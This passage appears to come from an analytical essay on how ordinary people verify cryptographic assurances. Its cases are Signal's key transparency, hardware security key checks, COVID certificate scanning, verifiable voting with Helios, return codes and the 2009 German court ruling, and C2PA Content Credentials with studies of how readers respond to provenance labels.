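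The auditors are meant to prevent a split view, in which a dishonest server shows Alice a log with the false key and Bob one with the real key. Signal's app requires signatures from all three auditors, so one honest auditor is enough to expose this. But the app accepts signatures up to seven days old, and Trail of Bits (2026) calculates that a malicious server could therefore maintain a split view for at most a week before warnings appeared. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing software from scratch and runs it without payment, and both facts would count in its favour on Goldman's list of evidence about experts.

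Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026), in *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, object that relying on a handful of auditors still concentrates trust too much. Cloudflare, for example, audits both WhatsApp and Signal. The researchers propose that users' apps detect split views by exchanging information about the log inside ordinary messages. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a design that also relies less on auditors, because users' devices check the log's consistency themselves.

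Users still have to trust the app that performs the check. It usually comes from the company that runs the server, so a dishonest company could change the app instead of the keys. For WhatsApp's web version, Cloudflare also holds a hash of the genuine code, and a browser extension checks the running code against it. Users must also trust that the person behind the phone number is the one they know. If a thief takes over Bob's account completely, the log correctly lists the thief's key and Alice can still get a green tick. Yen states this limit clearly, but a user who sees the words "Encryption verified" could easily conclude that Bob himself is at the other end.

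The warnings are ambiguous too. When Signal's app finds an unexpected key or cannot verify the log, it shows automatic verification as "currently unavailable". Verification can also be unavailable for harmless reasons, such as the user not having the contact's current phone number. Meunier and Galicer hope that users will "never have to do manual QR code verification again", but Signal and Trail of Bits tell people to fall back on the safety number when the automatic check fails. Users therefore have to do the difficult comparison when an attack is most likely.

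### Judging a security key by its box

A hardware security key is a small device that stores secret keys and signs with them, so malware on the owner's computer cannot copy the keys. YubiKeys use these keys to log in to websites, and hardware wallets use them to approve cryptocurrency payments. A criminal could replace or modify the device on its way to the buyer, so the buyer is supposed to check that it is authentic.

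Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *On the Usability of Authenticity Checks for Hardware Security Tokens*, examined nine devices and surveyed 62 wallet owners, 66 YubiKey owners and, for comparison, 66 smartphone owners. Among wallet owners, 74% said that undamaged, unopened packaging had made them trust the device, as did 65% of YubiKey owners. Some packaging makes tampering harder, but criminals can copy all of it. Holographic stickers are even weaker, since anyone can remove one with a hairdryer and buy a replacement. About half of the wallet and YubiKey owners thought the stickers prevented some kind of attack.

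Many of the devices also offer cryptographic checks. A YubiKey contains a certificate signed by its manufacturer, and the owner can test it on the company's website. Only 41% of YubiKey owners and 51% of wallet owners reported doing any manual check. Pfeffer and colleagues attribute the low rates more to poor information than to laziness. Only 30% of YubiKey owners said the manufacturer had provided instructions, and some checks require typing commands into a terminal.

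Some owners also believe that the checks cover more than they do. A check of the device's software cannot reveal an extra chip soldered into the device, but 22% of wallet owners believed that the automatic checks ruled out added hardware, and 38% believed that they ruled out altered hardware. Two-thirds of all respondents worked in IT, so the general public would probably do worse. Pfeffer and colleagues recommend automating the checks while showing users that the checks exist and what the results are. If a manual check is unavoidable, they recommend building it into the set-up so that nobody can skip it.

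### Certificates that looked right

During the COVID-19 pandemic, waiters and shop assistants in the European Union had to check cryptographic attestations at the door. The EU Digital COVID Certificate was a signed QR code that recorded a person's vaccination, recovery or test result. The checker was supposed to scan it with an official app, which verified the signature, and then compare the name and date of birth with an identity document. Checkers could not rely on the text and colours around the code, because customers controlled what their screens showed.

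Gerhardt, Ponticello and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Verification Behavior and Perceptions of Visual Digital Certificates*, interviewed 17 people in the German state of Saarland who checked certificates at work, and asked each to check three valid ones: one in a popular app, one on an unfamiliar black screen and one on paper.

Nine of the 17 always scanned the code, although four of these also considered how the certificate or the customer looked. Three scanned only sometimes, mostly when something looked odd. The other five generally did not scan, and judged the certificate by its look and the customer by how trustworthy they seemed. One participant explained, "I just make sure that it looks like mine, because mine is real." Participants were most suspicious of the unfamiliar screen, even though its code was as valid as the others.

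Equipment seems to have mattered more than understanding. Seven of the nine people whose employers gave them a scanning device always scanned, compared with two of the eight who had none. Some of those without one didn't know that anyone could download the official app. Only one participant understood digital signatures well, and several who knew nothing about them followed the procedure perfectly because they trusted the app. The sample was 17 people from one state, so the pattern is only suggestive.

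Some of the difficulties lay outside the cryptography. One woman working alone let in a group of men with obvious screenshots because she felt unable to refuse them. Gerhardt and colleagues note that staff who live partly on tips have a reason not to turn customers away. Even a perfect scan could not reveal that someone had obtained a genuine certificate by showing a pharmacy a forged paper vaccination record.

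Gerhardt and colleagues recommend removing the name, colours and other details from the screen that customers present, so that checkers can judge only the code. This would probably help checkers who have a scanner but skip it to save time. The five who did not scan would lose the only evidence they used, and unless their employers gave them a device, they would have to turn everyone away or let everyone in.

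## Verifiable voting and the German ruling of 2009

At a polling station with paper ballots, anyone can look into the empty box in the morning, watch each voter drop in one paper and stay for the count. As *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) points out, the assurance this gives is limited by how much the observers can monitor. A voting computer leaves them almost nothing to watch. Cryptographers have therefore developed end-to-end verifiable voting, in which voters and outsiders can check the result without trusting the computers that produced it. Hilt, Mack and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Checks but Doesn’t Alert*, break this down into three properties:

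- **Cast as intended.** The ballot that leaves the voter's device contains the voter's choice.
- **Recorded as cast.** The server stores that ballot unaltered.
- **Counted as recorded.** The result follows from the stored ballots.

The first two checks depend on individual voters. Anyone with suitable software can make the third.

### Voting with Helios

Adida (2008), in *Helios*, describes a web-based system for clubs, student governments and online communities. In its original version, a voter called Alice goes through these steps:

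1. Alice marks her choice on a ballot in her browser, without logging in.
2. The browser encrypts the choice together with a random number and shows her a hash of the result, which serves as her tracking code. Without the random number, anyone could encrypt each candidate's name in turn and see which one matched her ballot.
3. Alice can now challenge the browser. It then reveals the random number, and she can use a separate program to check that the encrypted ballot really contains her choice. Afterwards she has to encrypt a new ballot.
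4. When she decides to cast a ballot instead, the browser erases the choice and the random number, asks her to log in and sends the encrypted ballot.
5. Helios publishes every voter's name beside their encrypted ballot, and Alice looks for her tracking code.
6. After voting closes, Helios shuffles the ballots, decrypts them, and publishes the result with a proof of each step.

The challenge works because the browser has to show the code before Alice chooses whether to challenge it. If the browser has encrypted a vote for the wrong candidate, a challenge exposes this. Challenged ballots never count, since the random number would also let Alice prove to a vote buyer how she had voted. Helios does not otherwise try to prevent vote buying. To make the risk of online voting obvious, it even has a "Coerce Me!" button that emails such a proof for a ballot she can still cast.

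The shuffle separates the names from the votes, and Helios has to prove, without revealing the new order, that it replaced none of the ballots. It makes 80 extra shuffles of the same ballots, and for each one it reveals either how it made that shuffle or how to get from it to the real one. Revealing both would give away the order, but a cheating server could reveal at most one of them correctly. A hash of all the extra shuffles determines which it must reveal for each, so a cheating server has only a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of passing on any one attempt. In 2008 a laptop needed about four hours to check a whole election with 500 voters and two questions.

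### The German judgment

In 2005 about two million Germans voted for the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes electronically and counted them at the end of the day. Voters saw their entries on a display and polling staff saw a counter go up by one, but nobody could tell whether the machine had stored the vote it displayed. The interior ministry had approved the machines after tests by a federal institute, and refused to release the test reports to protect Nedap's trade secrets. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that had examined a similar Dutch model, told the court that someone with brief training could swap a storage chip in under five minutes.

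Two citizens contested the election. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* held that the use of these machines had been unconstitutional. It relied on the principle that elections are public, which it derived from the constitution's commitments to democracy, the republic and the rule of law. Under this principle, the public must be able to examine every essential step of an election unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. If the state uses voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps in casting votes and determining the result "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

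The judgment also rules out several substitutes for a check by citizens. A message that the machine has registered a vote is not enough, nor is a printout of the totals or a recount inside the same machine. Official testing, seals and criminal penalties cannot make up for the missing check. Publishing the source code would not help much either, because only specialists can evaluate it.

The judges did not dispute that laypeople can often reasonably rely on experts, as Hardwig argued, but they thought this was not enough for an election, in which citizens hand power to the state. They wanted "well-founded trust", much as O'Neill wanted trust to rest on evidence that people can assess. They also reasoned that large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, while one change to a program can affect every machine that runs it.

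Paper voting can meet this standard even though no citizen can watch every polling station. Any citizen can watch any one of them without special training, so voters can rely on other laypeople to watch the rest. The court also accepts postal voting, which the public cannot observe as closely, because it helps more people to vote. It found no comparable justification for voting computers. Faster results were not enough, since officials can usually announce a preliminary result within hours without them.

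The court did not ban electronic voting. Its examples of acceptable designs included a machine that prints each vote for the voter to check and keeps the paper for a recount, and a scanner that reads paper ballots. It left open whether other technical solutions could satisfy the principle. The court let the 2005 election stand because there was no indication that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, since the machines recorded almost nothing that could have revealed either problem.

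It is therefore uncertain whether end-to-end verifiable voting would pass the court's test. Voters can look up a tracking code without expertise, but they need it to understand why a matching code means that the right vote is on the list. Hardly anyone could check the 80 shuffles without relying on a program written by an expert. Helios would probably fail for this reason. A system that adds cryptographic checks to ordinary paper ballots has a better chance, because citizens could still recount the paper.

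### How many voters manage the checks

In an experiment published in 2014, 37 people in Houston voted with Helios and two paper-based systems. In Prêt à Voter, voters mark a ballot with the candidates in random order, shred the list of names and keep a copy of their marks. In Scantegrity II, a special pen reveals a code in each oval the voter fills in, and the voter can look up the codes online. *From Error to Error*, by Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, reports that participants failed to cast a vote in 42% of attempts and to verify their vote in 53%. With Helios, people most often failed to cast a vote because they did not log in after encrypting their ballot. Many wrongly believed they had voted. With Scantegrity II, only one person copied down all 27 codes correctly.

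Scantegrity's designers objected in *Scantegrity Responds to Rice Study* (McBurnett, Carback and colleagues, 2014) that participants had to scan the ballot and then put it in a separate box. All but one of the uncounted Scantegrity ballots came from people who had not done both. In the real system, the scanner sits on top of the box, and all 1,728 votes were counted when Takoma Park, Maryland, used it in 2009. The experiment also had no control group voting on an ordinary scanner with the same separate box.

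This is a convincing defence of Scantegrity as a way to cast a vote. It does not explain the failures with Helios, and McBurnett and colleagues themselves say that the online verification steps could almost certainly use improvement.

Other checks are easier. With return codes, each voter receives a sheet by post that lists a different secret code for every option. After the vote, the screen shows a code, and the voter compares it with the sheet's code for their choice. *How do I Verify my Vote* (2019) summarises an experiment in which everyone who used codes noticed a manipulated vote. In the same experiment, almost a quarter of those who used a challenge like the one in Helios failed to verify their vote at all.

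Voters may not check the paper printout that the German court suggested, or may not report errors in it. In an American study with 241 participants, researchers programmed voting machines to print one wrong choice on every ballot. The Fulcrum reports that 40% of participants checked the printout and about 7% told a poll worker about the error. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) argues that even fewer people would carry out cryptographic checks, which are harder. That is plausible for looking up signatures days after the election, but the results with return codes suggest that it does not hold for every cryptographic check, and much depends on whether the system prompts voters to make the comparison. Voters who mark a paper ballot by hand do not need to check a printout, because they make the record themselves.

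Voters may also notice a problem without reporting it. Hilt and colleagues studied this in a mock election with 437 online participants, who could scan a QR code with a second device to see the vote that the server had stored. Some participants used a copy of the system from a real election at the German association for computer science. Others used a version with simpler wording and stronger security cues, either with or without a step-by-step guide.

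For half of the study groups, the second device showed the wrong vote. For the others, the voting page omitted the QR code and displayed a green tick with the words "Your vote was already successfully checked for you". In an earlier experiment on the same kind of check, 96% of participants had noticed a changed vote but only 24% had noticed a missing check. These figures are probably too high, because all participants had completed the check once before.

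People detected and reported manipulation significantly more often with the improved version than with the copy of the real system. The guide helped people notice the missing check and made them more likely to report either manipulation. Its advantage is that voters can read beforehand what should happen, on paper that an attacker with access to their computer cannot alter.

### When a few checks are enough

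The designers of these systems do not expect everyone to check. Adida writes that a small random sample of voters who verify their votes is enough to defeat an attacker who replaces ballots, and that a single auditor can expose a false shuffle or decryption.

If a fraction *p* of voters check their votes and someone alters *k* votes at random, the chance that a voter detects at least one alteration is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as with swapped keys in messaging.

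| Share of voters who check | 10 altered votes | 100 altered votes | 500 altered votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

If 100,000 people vote and the winner leads by 1,000, an attacker has to change about 500 votes, because each change moves one vote from the winner to the loser. The argument is therefore stronger for voting than for messaging, where an attacker may want to deceive only one person. About 10% of online voters in Estonia verify their votes, according to Hilt and colleagues, and 25% did so in a German computer science association election. Either share looks like more than enough to detect an attack of that size.

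Adida also writes that Helios requires most voters to check. This can be consistent with the point about a small sample. A small sample is very likely to reveal fraud large enough to change most results, but it cannot establish that every vote is correct, and in an election decided by ten votes it may miss fraud that changed the result.

The formula also depends on the attacker being unable to predict who will check. Helios asks voters to log in only after they have filled in the ballot, which makes it harder to target particular people. But a dishonest server could ask them to log in first, or recognise them by their internet address. It could also add votes for people who never voted and so have no reason to look for a tracking code. Adida answers that outside auditors can contact the people on the public list and ask whether they voted.

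Above all, *p* must be the share of voters whose check leads to a complaint that reaches the authorities. In *Implementing and Evaluating the Usability of Reliable Voter Complaints*, Hilt, Mack and colleagues had 150 people in three groups vote online with papers they had received by post. Two of the groups had a code for making complaints. Of those who had the code and noticed a manipulation, 73% used it correctly, and the rest would have complained to the attacker.

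As a rough illustration, suppose 10% of voters check, 64% of these notice a changed vote (the figure from one laboratory study) and 73% of those complain properly. Then *p* is 4.7%, and 500 altered votes lead to about 23 complaints. If the attacker hides the check instead and only 24% notice, the number of complaints falls to about nine. The chance of at least one complaint is above 99.9% in both cases.

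But complaints help only if somebody believes them. Of the 100,000 voters, 10,000 checked their votes. If one in 200 of these misremembers their choice or misreads the screen, officials also receive 50 mistaken complaints. That number would vary by about seven by chance from one election to the next, so nine genuine complaints would be hard to notice, though 23 might be noticeable if officials knew how many mistaken ones to expect.

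Officials cannot open a ballot to settle a complaint without breaking the secrecy of the vote, and voters cannot prove which candidate they meant to choose. In Helios, the browser does not sign the encrypted ballot, so even a voter who detects a faulty ballot cannot prove that the browser produced it. An attacker could also organise false complaints to discredit an honest election. The Federal Constitutional Court wanted elections to be checkable partly so that officials could refute unjustified suspicion. They can do this with a public recount of hand-marked paper ballots.

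### Online voting in Switzerland

Swiss cantons that offer online voting have relied on return codes since 2015, and the law now prescribes an extended version. If the code on the screen matches the one on the printed sheet sent by post, the voter enters a confirmation code and receives a final code. Several independent servers have to agree on the vote before they can produce the right code, so one honest server is enough to prevent a false match. Voters also have to trust the printer and the postal service, since anyone who knows the codes could fake a match.

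Comparing the codes takes no expert knowledge, but people still miss problems. In *Individual verifiability with return codes*, 65% of participants who had watched an explanatory video detected and reported a manipulation. *Towards improving the efficacy of code-based verification in internet voting* found in a laboratory study with 128 people that a redesigned code sheet and website significantly improved detection compared with the Swiss originals. Voters can also forget the confirmation step, in which case their vote does not count.

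If the codes do not match, voters have to stop and contact their canton, and they can still vote on paper where that option exists. In St. Gallen they can phone or email. Hilt and colleagues object that an attacker who controls the voter's device could intercept the message and fake a reply. Estonia tells voters who distrust their computer to vote again, and to contact the police if something is seriously wrong.

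Swiss federal rules that took effect in 2022 require auditors to verify a mathematical proof of the result and the operator to publish the source code. They also limit online voting to 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the country's, with exceptions for groups such as citizens living abroad. Relying on expert scrutiny and public source code would be hard to reconcile with the German judgment, under which neither can replace a check that citizens can make themselves.

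Expert scrutiny has already proved useful in Switzerland. In 2019 Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague examined the code of a new version of Swiss Post's voting system and found that an insider could have altered votes and still produced a proof that passed verification. No canton had yet used that version in an election.

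## Content Credentials for photographs and video

Content Credentials are signed records of where a photograph, video or other file came from and how people have changed it since. They follow a standard written by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, trace the coalition to the 2021 merger of a project started by Adobe with one started by Microsoft and the BBC. Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Sony later joined its steering committee.

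A fake news report in April 2022 gave the BBC a particular reason to want such a standard. The report carried the BBC's logo and watermark and blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a station in Donbas. IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, quotes the BBC's Laura Ellis as saying that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials". If the BBC had signed its genuine videos, viewers who had learned to expect a signature could have noticed that the fake had none, although signing would not have stopped the fake.

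### From camera to screen

The basic unit of the standard is the assertion, a single statement about a file, such as when a camera took a photograph or that someone cropped it. A news photograph might collect its history in these steps:

1. The camera hashes the image and stores the hash in an assertion, beside others that give the time, the camera model and perhaps the place.
2. The camera gathers the assertions into a "claim" and signs it with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.
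3. A timestamping authority may add a signed date.
4. A picture editor crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard. The program creates a second manifest, which lists the edit, names the original as an "ingredient" and contains the hash of the new version. The program signs this manifest with its own key.
5. The news website publishes the file with both manifests, and may add a third in its own name.
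6. The reader's software hashes the file, verifies the signatures and checks the signers' certificates against a list of trusted authorities.

An AI image generator follows the same first two steps as the camera, except that one of its assertions gives AI as the source.

Cropping changes the hash, so a reader who has only the cropped version cannot compare it with the camera's manifest. The reader relies on the editing program's signed account to link the two.

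The trust list works like a browser's built-in list of certificate authorities. At first, software used an interim list. In slides for the press standards body IPTC, Quinn (2025) described a plan to freeze this list on 1 January 2026 and move to an official one, which C2PA ties to a product certification programme. According to the slides, anything signed while an old certificate was in force will always count as valid under the older rules.

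### What the viewer sees

Few readers want to see a list of hashes. C2PA's guidance for designers therefore recommends four levels of detail:

- **Level 1** is a small icon, normally a pin with the letters "cr", which indicates that the file has credentials.
- **Level 2** is a short summary that names the signer and gives the date and, where relevant, the use of AI.
- **Level 3** is the full history, including edits and ingredients.
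- **Level 4** is a separate tool for journalists, lawyers and forensic experts, with all the technical data.

The guidance also describes what to show when a check fails.

| What the software finds | What the guidance recommends |
|---|---|
| The record matches the file, the signature is valid and the signer is on a trust list | The icon, without an additional mark of approval |
| The signature is valid, but the signer is not on a supported list | A warning such as "The identity of the signer can't be verified" |
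| The certificate has expired, or someone changed the file with software that keeps no record | A warning such as "These Content Credentials contain incomplete provenance" |
| Someone has tampered with the record, or it does not match the file | No record at all, or a message that there is a problem with it |

The last two rows overlap. If a photographer brightens a signed picture in an older program, the file no longer matches its hash, so one website could show a warning while another shows nothing. C2PA expects such unrecorded changes to be common until more software supports the standard, so most failed checks will have an innocent cause, as with browser warnings.

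### True records of misleading pictures

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) states that the signature certifies that nobody has altered the record since the holder of a particular key signed it, but not that the record's assertions are true. In its guidance, the coalition similarly tells designers not to make definitive claims about authenticity.

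An entirely accurate provenance record can still accompany a false story. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) used the real example of an unedited photograph of a meteor above a volcano. The angle made the meteor look as if it was heading into the crater, and people shared the picture with a caption saying it had fallen in. Scientists calculated that it probably fell about ten kilometres away. The error was in the caption, so a camera could have signed every detail of the photograph correctly.

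A camera can also sign a staged scene, or a sharp photograph of an AI-generated picture on a screen. In both cases the signature correctly attests that this camera recorded this image at this time, but a viewer would be wrong to infer that the event happened.

The signature covers a location equally well whether it came from the camera's own satellite receiver or somebody typed it in afterwards, although the typed location is weaker evidence. C2PA recommends labelling the first "Recorded by the capture device" and the second "Entered by the creator", but readers can see these labels only if they open the summary. An AI-generated image with a valid record can even have the same icon as a news photograph.

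### A revoked camera certificate and tools that disagree

In 2025 Adam Horshack showed how to use a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. The signature was genuine because the camera had made it, but the record gave a false impression of where the picture came from. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate that November.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, later checked the image with two tools that count as conforming to the standard. Adobe's Inspect reported that the signature was valid, Verifieddit reported that it was invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

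The standard makes checking for revocation optional, out of concern for privacy. Software that does check must ask the certificate authority about one certificate at a time, which can reveal to the authority what somebody is looking at. The standard forbids software from downloading a list of all revoked certificates and checking it privately. Golaszewski and colleagues think this is backwards, and their argument is convincing, because the forbidden method would largely solve the privacy problem.

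As with signed software, strict checking would also reject genuine photographs signed with a misused certificate, unless a timestamp showed that they predated the misuse. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that they could replace a picture's timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.

They found three other problems:

- **Unprotected parts of the file.** The standard lets a device leave some data out of the hash so that photographers can remove it later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone did this with the location. The researchers inserted a false one, and a conforming tool displayed it without a warning.
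- **Expiry.** A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.
- **Certification.** The programme for certifying products relies largely on what companies report about themselves. Nobody examines the source code.

C2PA's specification makes only two security promises, that software can detect changes to the record and to the protected parts of the file. The revocation gap undermines these promises, since anyone who has a compromised key can sign a new record for a fake. Golaszewski and colleagues added three goals of their own, among them that all conforming tools should agree. They report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April,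 addressed none of their remaining concerns. The researchers call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

### What happens to the record on social media

These weaknesses matter only if the record reaches the reader, and on social media it often does not. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. According to the text in the AI Incident Database, none kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that users had to click to read and that did not mention AI. The owners of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn sit on C2PA's steering committee.

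The online publication Indicator ran a larger test that October. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such material. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and again found inconsistent results, which depended largely on the combination of tool and platform. IPTC notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise them.

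Meta marks its images with a standard text field that describes the source. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Google and Meta read such fields to label AI images although the fields are unsigned. Anyone can therefore add or delete them with ordinary software. A reader who sees "AI info" under a picture usually cannot tell whether the platform relied on a signature, an unsigned field, the uploader's statement or its own guess.

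Platforms now use all of these methods. When TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, it said it had labelled more than three billion videos. According to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), this total combines Content Credentials, watermarks and labels added by creators. The total does not measure how many AI videos went unlabelled. Hutchinson reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026) that X began testing automatic detection in November.

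On 2 December Instagram announced that it would stop recommending posts by people who fail to label realistic AI content. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, quotes the company as admitting that "our systems may not always get this right". Creators can ask for a review, but viewers who saw a wrong label will rarely learn the outcome.

Wrong labels also affect honest photographers. Vít's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes ordinary photographs labeled "Made with AI" or "AI info". In its guidance, C2PA warns against "Made with AI" because the phrase doesn't distinguish an invented scene from a real photograph with a small AI retouch.

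A signer can partly remedy stripped credentials by keeping a copy of the record online and embedding an invisible watermark in the picture that leads software back to the copy. A fingerprint calculated from the image can also lead software to the copy. The remedy helps only if the platform looks for the watermark, and it introduces new risks. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites research in which attackers craft a different picture that inherits someone else's record.

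### What a missing credential means

A missing credential does not show that a picture is fake, because the photographer may have used an older camera, switched the feature off, or uploaded the picture to a platform that removed the record. The larger the share of genuine pictures that reach viewers with their credentials, the more a missing credential should count against a picture.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one picture in ten is fake and that no fake carries a camera's credentials.

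| Genuine pictures that reach the viewer with credentials | Chance that a picture without them is fake |
|---|---|
| None, because the platform strips them all | 10% |
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 69% |

While few photographers use Content Credentials, a person who distrusts every unsigned picture will mostly distrust honest photographers. If almost all photographers used them, that suspicion would be justified, but it would harm those who cannot afford a new camera.

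A missing AI label can mislead in the opposite direction. If a platform labels some AI images, viewers may think the unlabelled ones are real, which C2PA's guidance calls the implied truth effect. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of these, roughly the rate in Indicator's first audit. An unlabelled picture still has a 40% chance of being AI-generated, so the missing label is only weak evidence that the picture is real.

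### How readers respond to the labels

Feng and colleagues tested whether showing a file's history helps people judge it. They asked 595 people in the US and UK to rate nine images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed. Participants said, on scales from 1 to 5, how much they trusted each one and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again after the team added an icon that opened a panel with the file's history. The team based the histories on research by the fact-checking site Snopes and on image credits, and invented plausible signers.

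Histories helped most when they showed that a picture was a composite, assembled from several others to deceive. Agreement with the false claim fell by 0.92 points for a composite on a lifestyle subject and by 0.82 points for composites on national subjects.

About half of the participants saw intact records on every post. For the rest, the team marked some records as "incomplete" or "invalid" without explaining these words. The table shows how much agreement with the claims changed.

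| Record shown | Change when the claim was true | Change when the claim was false |
|---|---|---|
| Intact on every post | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Intact, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Judgements improved in five of the eight groups, where improvement means agreeing more with true claims or less with false ones. They got worse in two, where an honest post had a faulty record. Each of those results is based on very few posts, but the team also compared the same post with and without the fault. Agreement with a genuine news picture was 1.16 points lower when it was marked "invalid" than when its record was intact.

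Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with that of the picture. One participant, for example, asked in the comments for green, red and grey icons to show whether the content was trustworthy. Some doubt about an invalid record is reasonable, because "invalid" meant deliberate tampering in this experiment, but an incomplete record usually means only that somebody used the wrong software. An attacker could exploit the confusion by damaging the record of a genuine picture, which is much easier than forging a signature.

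None of the 18 versions of the icon and its wording made a significant difference. Participants rated their understanding of the panel at 4.1 out of 5, which is high given the mistakes they made.

No group rated the posts twice without seeing histories, so a second look may explain part of the change. Participants had just seen a picture explaining the icon, and a couple said they would otherwise have missed it. Three of the five authors worked for Adobe or the BBC and had reason to hope for a better result, which makes the unfavourable findings more credible.

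Forstner, Lysova and colleagues looked at news websites instead. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (2025), they gave 202 people in the UK and US a choice of articles. One group saw no labels. The others saw some pictures with a simplified C2PA label or an "Image Trust Score", a letter grade that was modelled on food nutrition labels and was always an A.

When asked what the label described, 44% of people who had seen one included "How trustworthy the article is" among their answers, although the label referred only to the picture. Misunderstanding was probably more common than that, because Forstner and colleagues also accepted as correct the answers that the label showed how much of the picture was real or how trustworthy the picture was, and a C2PA record establishes neither.

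Participants could click on the label or a question mark for an explanation. In the three groups with labels, between 2% and 6% did. If readers behave similarly elsewhere, nearly everyone will stop at the first of the four levels, the icon, which gives the least information.

All three labels significantly raised trust in the article, but none significantly raised trust in the picture, which averaged 4.81 out of 7 without a label and between 4.93 and 5.20 with one. The groups had only about 50 people each, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect on the picture. Still, the clearest effect was on trust in the article, which the labels did not cover. Shoppers in the padlock studies similarly judged a shop by the security of its connection.

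*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment. In late 2024, 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway each saw six previews of news articles, three from an outlet highly trusted in their country and three from a less trusted one. In the UK, these were the BBC and The Sun. The picture had no label or one of three: a logo, a summary of the source, date and place, or a full panel that also explained how the outlet had verified and edited the picture.

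Participants gave their ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average gain over previews without a label.

| Label | Clarity about the picture's origin | Credibility of the outlet's pictures | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Summary | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

More detail increased trust, although the logo alone had no effect for outlets in the US. The gain was slightly larger for the less trusted outlets, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail. The full panel raised trust by half a point, which is substantial given the gap of about one point between the two kinds of outlet. Age, sex and political views did not significantly change the effect.

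The previews displayed the label and picture prominently, and people saw them in a survey, not while reading the news. Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the labels look more effective than they would be on a real website.

### Whether more trust is a success

Participants in the largest experiment saw mock-ups of labels, with no signatures for their software to check. Most of the details on the labels came from the outlets and picture agencies, but the team generated any that were missing and used the same placeholder text for the edits to every picture. Participants could not tell which details were real. The experiment therefore measured how the appearance of a label affects trust, and a forged label would presumably have had the same effect.

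Trattner and colleagues regard the added trust as a gain. They note that fakes damage honest news organisations too, and that only 32% of Americans trust the mass media. In their account, a detailed label lets readers inspect where a picture came from, which leads them to find the outlet's pictures fairer and more accurate, and so to trust the outlet more. The data fit this account, because the label had no separate effect on trust in the outlet once the team controlled for the credibility of the pictures. In the paper's ethics checklist, the researchers write that they "envision no negative impact" from making news more transparent.

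They also cite a finding that people are generally worse at recognising true news than false news, which could strengthen their case. If most labels appear on honest journalism, a general increase in trust could correct more mistakes than it causes.

But this depends on who displays the labels. The team left out Norway's least trusted outlet, Document.no, because of its history of spreading misinformation. The experiment therefore does not show whether a label would raise trust in such a site as much as in an honest one, in which case labels would not help readers tell the two apart. A propagandist could put a false article under a genuine photograph with valid credentials, and the 44% who take the label as a verdict on the article would be misled.

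It would be much more reasonable to count added trust as a success if the browser checked the signature and drew the label itself, outside the website's control. A forged panel would then be harder to pass off as real, and the browser could remove the label if the certificate was revoked. Feng's participants responded when a record was marked as faulty, so the result of a check does affect readers. An experiment that gave some readers valid credentials and others forged or revoked ones could show whether their trust depends on the credentials' validity or only on their design.

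### Governments, newsrooms and the law in 2026

The British government began a trial of Content Credentials in October 2026. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* tells the public that they can use Adobe's Inspect tool to check "instantly" who created a picture, whether anyone edited it and whether it came from an official channel. The same tool accepted Nikon's revoked certificate. Only a small minority of Forstner's participants opened an explanation one click away, and inspecting a file on another website takes considerably more effort. Journalists and fact-checkers, whom the announcement also addresses, are more likely to do it. The trial covers only some government content, so a missing credential does not show that an announcement is fake.

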